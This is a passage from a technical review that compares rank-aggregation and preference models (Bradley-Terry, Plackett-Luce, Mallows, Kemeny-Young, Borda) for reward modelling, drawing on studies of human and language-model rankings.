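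Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on real rankings from groups of five people, who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They combined 500 topics at a time and described each statement by 768 features from a frozen language model.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest slack | 0.7% | 1.9% |
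| Slack plus penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The total slack was about 0.002 with η = 0.00001. Ignoring the features would have raised it to as much as 0.02, so using them reduced the slack by up to about nine-tenths.

The comparison that produced this large difference from Bradley-Terry favours the new programs. They are fitted to the same majority preferences they are tested on, whereas Bradley-Terry is trained on every rater's vote. The second program's penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on those labels would have been a fairer comparison. The percentages also describe the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show how well either reward orders new statements. The clearest finding is that Bradley-Terry training reversed unanimous preferences about a tenth as often as other majority preferences.

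### Richer features and majority cycles

If fixed features cause the trouble, adding more of them should help. Dong and colleagues argue that it helps in one way and hurts in another. Let p be the share of raters who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average share over all pairs that the features can't tell apart from this one. If the reward model predicts a share q, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

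average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the features fail to capture. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single set of scores fits what they do capture. Richer features reduce the first term but may raise the second by exposing majority cycles.

Their example has three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority. If the feature doesn't distinguish the first response from the third, the visible shares all average one half. Equal scores fit those shares perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the cycle becomes visible and all the excess loss is agreement cost. The excess loss is about 0.057 per pair in both cases.

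Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features in experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. They conclude that the best number depends on the dataset. But if a larger set of features includes the smaller one, a reward can leave the added features unused and reproduce its old scores, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data can't rise. Any increase must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting. The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis because it estimates how much of the loss would remain however good the features became.

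### From fixed features to trained networks

Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case, because developers often train the features too. A fully trained network could move C′ away from C in its feature space and then score C′ higher, which the counterexample does not allow.

The number of features roughly indicates when the fixed-feature results matter. A final layer with 4,096 weights can produce any pattern of score gaps as long as the feature differences are linearly independent, and at most 4,096 of them can be. Four responses to a prompt give three independent differences, so the layer can produce any score gaps for at most 1,365 prompts. MultiPref alone has about 10,000 pairs, so with frozen features the restriction applies to datasets of ordinary size. Training the whole network relaxes the restriction considerably, but nobody has measured by how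 much.

Joint training doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop in which the developer repeatedly refits the features and the reward, then moves the policy towards high-reward responses. Neither the error from the features nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the loop settles only when all the responses the policy still produces have equal rewards. This last result depends on measuring each update from the previous policy. With a KL penalty always measured from the original model, the loop could settle earlier.

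Assuming that raters are linear may be harder to defend than assuming that features are fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy find linearity more realistic when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an AI model judges each pair by each principle. Unanimity is also more common in that setting. If 23 people each had a 95% chance of preferring the same response, they would all agree only 31% of the time, so Pareto optimality would not constrain the ranking of most pairs. Three principles would all agree 86% of the time, and a reward that ranked a less helpful and more harmful answer higher would clearly be a failure.

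The theorems show such failures are possible, and the test on ranked statements suggests they are uncommon with frozen features. For a fully trained reward model, a developer could measure the rate directly by setting aside prompts on which several raters all agreed and counting how often the model reverses their shared preference.

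## How do the methods compare on real and simulated rankings?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues argued for random utility models over Condorcet's approach, but their experiments compared two random utility models, Plackett-Luce and one with normal noise. They didn't test the Kemeny-Young ranking or the Mallows model behind it, so their results don't help someone choose between estimating scores and estimating an order. Later studies have made that comparison, though mostly on simulated rankings or on tasks with a right answer.

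### Normal noise against Plackett-Luce

Azari Soufiani and colleagues first tested their Monte Carlo method on simulated rankings of 5 or 10 items. Neighbouring items' scores were one apart, and the noise was normal with a variance of 2 or 4, so a rater put two neighbours in the right order 69% of the time with the smaller variance and 64% with the larger. The fitted order came closer to the true one with more raters, but improved more slowly when the variance was larger. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

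Another test used 280 votes on 15 candidates from a real election. Since nobody knows the true order of the candidates, the test treated the order fitted to all 280 votes as the truth and measured how well smaller samples reproduced it. Orders fitted to half the votes had an average Kendall correlation above 0.4 with the full order. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, so at 0.4 two orders agree on 70% of pairs. That is not very stable, given that the smaller samples came from the full set of votes.

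The comparison with Plackett-Luce used data from the same election and from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked 10 kinds of sushi. The researchers fitted both models to 10 or 50 randomly chosen rankings and calculated the log-likelihood of 100 other rankings under each model. The table shows the normal model's log-likelihood on those held-out rankings minus that of Plackett-Luce, with the standard deviation in brackets.

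| Rankings used for fitting | Sushi | Election |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −56.1 (89.5) | 91.3 (103.8) |
| 50 | 40.1 (5.1) | 87.4 (30.5) |

With 50 rankings, the normal model made a held-out sushi ranking about 1.5 times as probable as Plackett-Luce did, and a held-out vote about 2.4 times. With 10 rankings, the results varied too much to favour either model.

The normal model also had a separate variance for every item, so its better fit does not show that normal noise describes people better than Gumbel noise. A kind of sushi that many people love and many others hate would get a large variance in the normal model, but Plackett-Luce can't vary the variance by item. The better fit may therefore come from representing differences in taste.

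*Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that earlier work had distributed and analysed the sushi rankings in reverse order, from worst to best. Reversal makes no difference to a model with normal noise, but it matters for Plackett-Luce, which assumes that people choose from the top down. Plackett-Luce fits the reversed rankings slightly better than the correct ones, so if the 2012 test used the reversed data, the mistake probably helped it.

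### Mallows against Plackett-Luce

The noise models behind the two methods are more alike than their formulas suggest. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) writes the Mallows model, like Plackett-Luce, as a sequence of choices. At each step, a response's chance of coming next shrinks by a factor of φ for every remaining response that is truly better.

For three responses with the true order A, B, C and p = 0.6, so that φ is 2/3, the Mallows model gives first-choice probabilities of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19. A Plackett-Luce model with those weights makes the same predictions unless the rater picks B first. Mallows then gives A a 60% chance of beating C, because they are neighbours once B is removed, while Plackett-Luce still uses their original weights and gives 69%. If the Mallows model were true, it would take about 500 rankings, on average, to make Mallows 20 times as probable as this Plackett-Luce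 model.

Tests on real rankings give conflicting results about which model fits better. According to *Choosing to Rank*, a Mallows-type model predicted held-out rankings poorly, probably because its tails are too thin for human data. Its probabilities fall by a constant factor with each extra disagreement, so a few unusual raters can sharply lower its score. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024), however, cites a study in which people ranked potatoes and Mallows gave a more accurate consensus than Plackett-Luce. It also reports a similar result for mixtures of the two models.

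*Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) replaces the Mallows model's Kendall tau distance with one learned from the data. In repeated held-out tests on sushi rankings and on college football and basketball rankings, this version outperformed both standard Mallows and Plackett-Luce. These results give little reason to trust either standard model as a description of how people rank things, though a good fit does not determine which response a developer should reward.

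### Recovering a known order

Simulations can measure how often a method finds the truth, but an estimator should do well on data from its own noise model. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, therefore tested several methods under two kinds of noise. Half the tests used Condorcet's noise, which favours Kemeny-Young, and half used normal noise, which favours a Thurstone model fitted to the pairwise comparisons. For each noise level, they simulated 100,000 groups of 10 raters ranking four items.

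Borda performed almost identically to the Thurstone fit, including under normal noise. Under Condorcet's noise, Kemeny-Young was slightly better than Borda when p was above 0.6. When raters were less reliable than that, Borda made fewer mistakes, even though Kemeny-Young is the maximum likelihood estimate.

This is possible because the most likely order is not always the one with the fewest expected mistakes. In the earlier example of five raters, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If p is 0.55 and all six orders were equally plausible beforehand, the most likely order is A, B, C, with a probability of 29%. But the orders with B above A have a total probability of 51%, so the order with the fewest expected mistakes is B, A, C, which is also the Borda order. Above p ≈ 0.584, both criteria give A, B, C.

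De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, found the same kind of gap in larger experiments. The simple Copeland rule had a smaller average error than Kemeny-Young, both on rankings simulated from the Mallows model and on real ones. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) compares methods for picking a short list of good options. Borda beat Kemeny-Young and the other rules by a large margin when raters submitted noisy orders.

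Kemeny-Young does better when raters are more reliable. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 raters who each ranked 10 of 100 items. Under Mallows noise, where raters put neighbouring items in the right order about 71% of the time, Kemeny-Young came closest to the true order. Under Plackett-Luce noise, the Plackett-Luce estimate came closest. They did not include Copeland in that test.

The number of raters matters more than these differences. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) cites a proof that, under Mallows noise, the number of full rankings needed to recover the order grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. If raters order each pair correctly at least 60% of the time, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 240 rankings are enough to get all the majorities among four responses right with 95% probability, and about 575 for 100 responses. When all the majorities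 are right, Kemeny-Young returns the true order. Human feedback rarely includes 240 rankings of the same four responses, so in practice any of these methods will often get the order wrong.

### People ranking puzzles and dots

Mao, Procaccia and Chen then collected about 6,400 rankings from 1,300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some people ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the fewest moves needed to solve them. Others ranked four pictures by the number of dots in each, for example 200, 203, 206 and 209. Both tasks have a right answer, and the researchers could make them harder by starting the puzzles further from the solution or making the dot counts more similar.

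They applied each method to random groups of 10 people. Plurality (which counts only first places) and maximin made more mistakes than the rest in recovering the whole order, but none of Kemeny-Young, Borda and the Thurstone fit was clearly the best. In finding the best item, Borda was consistently among the methods with the most mistakes, although it had done well in simulation. Plurality did much better at this than theory had predicted and never came last.

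This experiment is the closest available comparison to ranking responses for a language model. It has the right number of items and uses real people, who did not behave as either noise model predicts. However, it does not test Plackett-Luce, because the Thurstone fit assumes normal noise. Everyone was also trying to find the same correct order, so the experiment can show how well the methods correct mistakes but not how well they handle people who want different things.

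### Assuming only an order

If neither noise model describes raters well, a developer could use a permutation-based model, which assumes less. It assumes that the responses have an order and that a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any third response. It does not require a score for each response or a formula that turns score gaps into probabilities.

This is strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy, as do the pairwise probabilities in the Condorcet and Mallows models. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) places it in the middle of a hierarchy, with models based on scores below it and models that allow majority cycles at the top.

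A permutation-based model's extra freedom matters when the score gaps between A and B and between B and C don't sum to the gap between A and C. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C, as Condorcet's model would predict. A permutation-based model can match all three shares. If raters compare each pair equally often, Bradley-Terry predicts 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C. Collecting more data wouldn't fix this mismatch.

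Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that, despite this flexibility, the error in the estimated pairwise probabilities shrinks at the same rate as in the standard score-based models. A developer therefore loses little accuracy by dropping the Bradley-Terry formula, even if it is true. But the best estimator is hard to compute, like the Kemeny-Young ranking, and the faster methods they propose achieve the best rate only in special cases. A table of pairwise probabilities also can't score a new response, which a reward model has to do.

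### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Berker and colleagues' split test favours the rule that gives the most similar results for two random halves of the raters. It counts a tie as half a disagreement, since otherwise a rule that always ranked everything as tied would get a perfect score.

In one example, a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them A > C > B and a third rank them B > C > A. Counting first places separates the responses clearly, because A has two-thirds of the first places, B has one-third and C has none. Counting last places doesn't separate them, because each response has a third, so chance decides the order within each half. The method therefore chooses first places over last places without assuming anything about how raters make mistakes.

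The most relevant test on real data used peer reviews of proposals for telescope time. In one round, 1,635 reviewers each ranked 10 of 1,635 proposals. Plackett-Luce and Borda gave similarly consistent results, and Kemeny-Young was notably less consistent.

Two features of the test put Kemeny-Young at a disadvantage. The solver had only 15 minutes per split, so it returned the best ranking it had found, which may not have been the optimum. The reviewers had compared at most 5.5% of all pairs of proposals. Plackett-Luce can still order two proposals that nobody compared by using their results against others, while many orders may be equally good under Kemeny-Young. Neither problem arises when every rater ranks the same four responses, so the test is better evidence about long lists with few comparisons than about human feedback for one prompt.

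No single rule performed best across the elections in US cities. In 21 of 25 elections, at least one rule gave identical orders for both halves, but it was not always the same rule. This suggests that developers should run the test on their own data rather than rely on a general ranking of methods.

If raters move a response up, the split test may select a different rule and the response may end up lower, a side effect that a fixed rule would not have. Berker and colleagues prove that any procedure of this type has this flaw if it treats raters equally and responds symmetrically when every ranking is reversed. However, if every rule on the developer's list satisfies pairwise majority consistency, the chosen result will too.

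### Ranking language models

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models from 2024 answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written which. They pooled the six rankings for each question and compared the pooled rankings with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena. The table gives average correlations on a set of general questions.

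| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single model on each measure | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Kemeny-Young agreed best with people on the Pearson measure. On the Kendall measure it came just behind Dodgson's rule, which ranks options by how few swaps in the ballots each would need to beat all the others. These leads are small compared with the variation between questions, across which the Pearson correlation for Kemeny-Young ranged from −0.77 to 1.

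Gao and colleagues found much closer agreement after averaging the Kemeny-Young rankings over many questions. The Pearson correlation was 0.94 on school mathematics problems and 0.91 on creative writing. Ranking the models by accuracy gave only 0.32 on mathematics. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the accuracy ranking agreed with people slightly better than the Kemeny-Young ranking did.

The comparison did not include Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce. It scored each method against one overall ranking of the models, not against people's views of the particular answers, so a method scored lower for correctly ranking a weaker model's good answer highly. Because the judges were language models, the study doesn't show how Kemeny-Young handles rankings from people with conflicting values.

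*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) tests Plackett-Luce by using it to recover existing leaderboards from results on individual test questions. The Plackett-Luce rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.80 with three leaderboards, compared with 0.85, 0.97 and 0.69 for the method that Chatbot Arena uses. The study includes neither Kemeny-Young rankings nor human raters, so the two studies together don't show whether Kemeny-Young or Plackett-Luce agrees better with people.

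### Random pairs and balanced pairs

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, asked how to get the most from a limited number of comparisons. They simulated 100 items, each with one true value. An item with a higher value was more likely to win, and items with similar values often tied. They measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with the true values.

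With about 550 randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry did better than Borda. Borda did much better when every item was compared with every other item once, which takes 4,950 pairs, and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Bradley-Terry needed about 20,000 random pairs to match that. For most numbers of pairs, the best method was a tournament that repeatedly paired items when the result was hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 pairs on average, and Bradley-Terry needed more than 17,500 to do better.

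These figures mainly compare ways of choosing pairs, rather than Borda with Bradley-Terry. The two methods give the same order in a round robin, so the balanced pairs would have improved Bradley-Terry as well. The Bradley-Terry algorithm used for these figures also takes only 20 small steps, so with 550 pairs it probably stops well short of the maximum likelihood estimate.

In practice, comparisons should be chosen carefully, whichever estimator is used afterwards. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos similarly say that their methods improve the data for a reward model and are not meant to replace Bradley-Terry. They did not train a reward model, and they gave every simulated rater the same true values. Their tournament treats a pair that splits raters evenly as informative, but if raters disagree because their tastes differ, asking about the pair again won't reveal which response is better.

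### Training a language model

No published study seems to compare a language model trained on Kemeny-Young rankings with one trained on Plackett-Luce rankings. The nearest experiments change how much each rater counts. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 raters in MultiPref and uses these estimates in direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the answers, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral 7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) adds a similar method to three kinds of preference training, using MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 pairs on which raters disagreed.

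The gains show that how a method handles disagreement among raters can noticeably change the trained model. We can't conclude from them that the change is fair to the raters, because a single automated judge can't distinguish correcting careless answers from giving less weight to people with unusual tastes.

A direct test would need several people to rank the same responses, as in OpenAI's collective alignment data. Researchers could train one model on the Plackett-Luce likelihood and another on each prompt's Kemeny-Young ranking, after choosing how far apart to space the ranked responses' rewards. They would then need new raters to judge both models, and would have to report the results separately for groups with different preferences, because an average win rate would hide the cases where the choice of method matters most.
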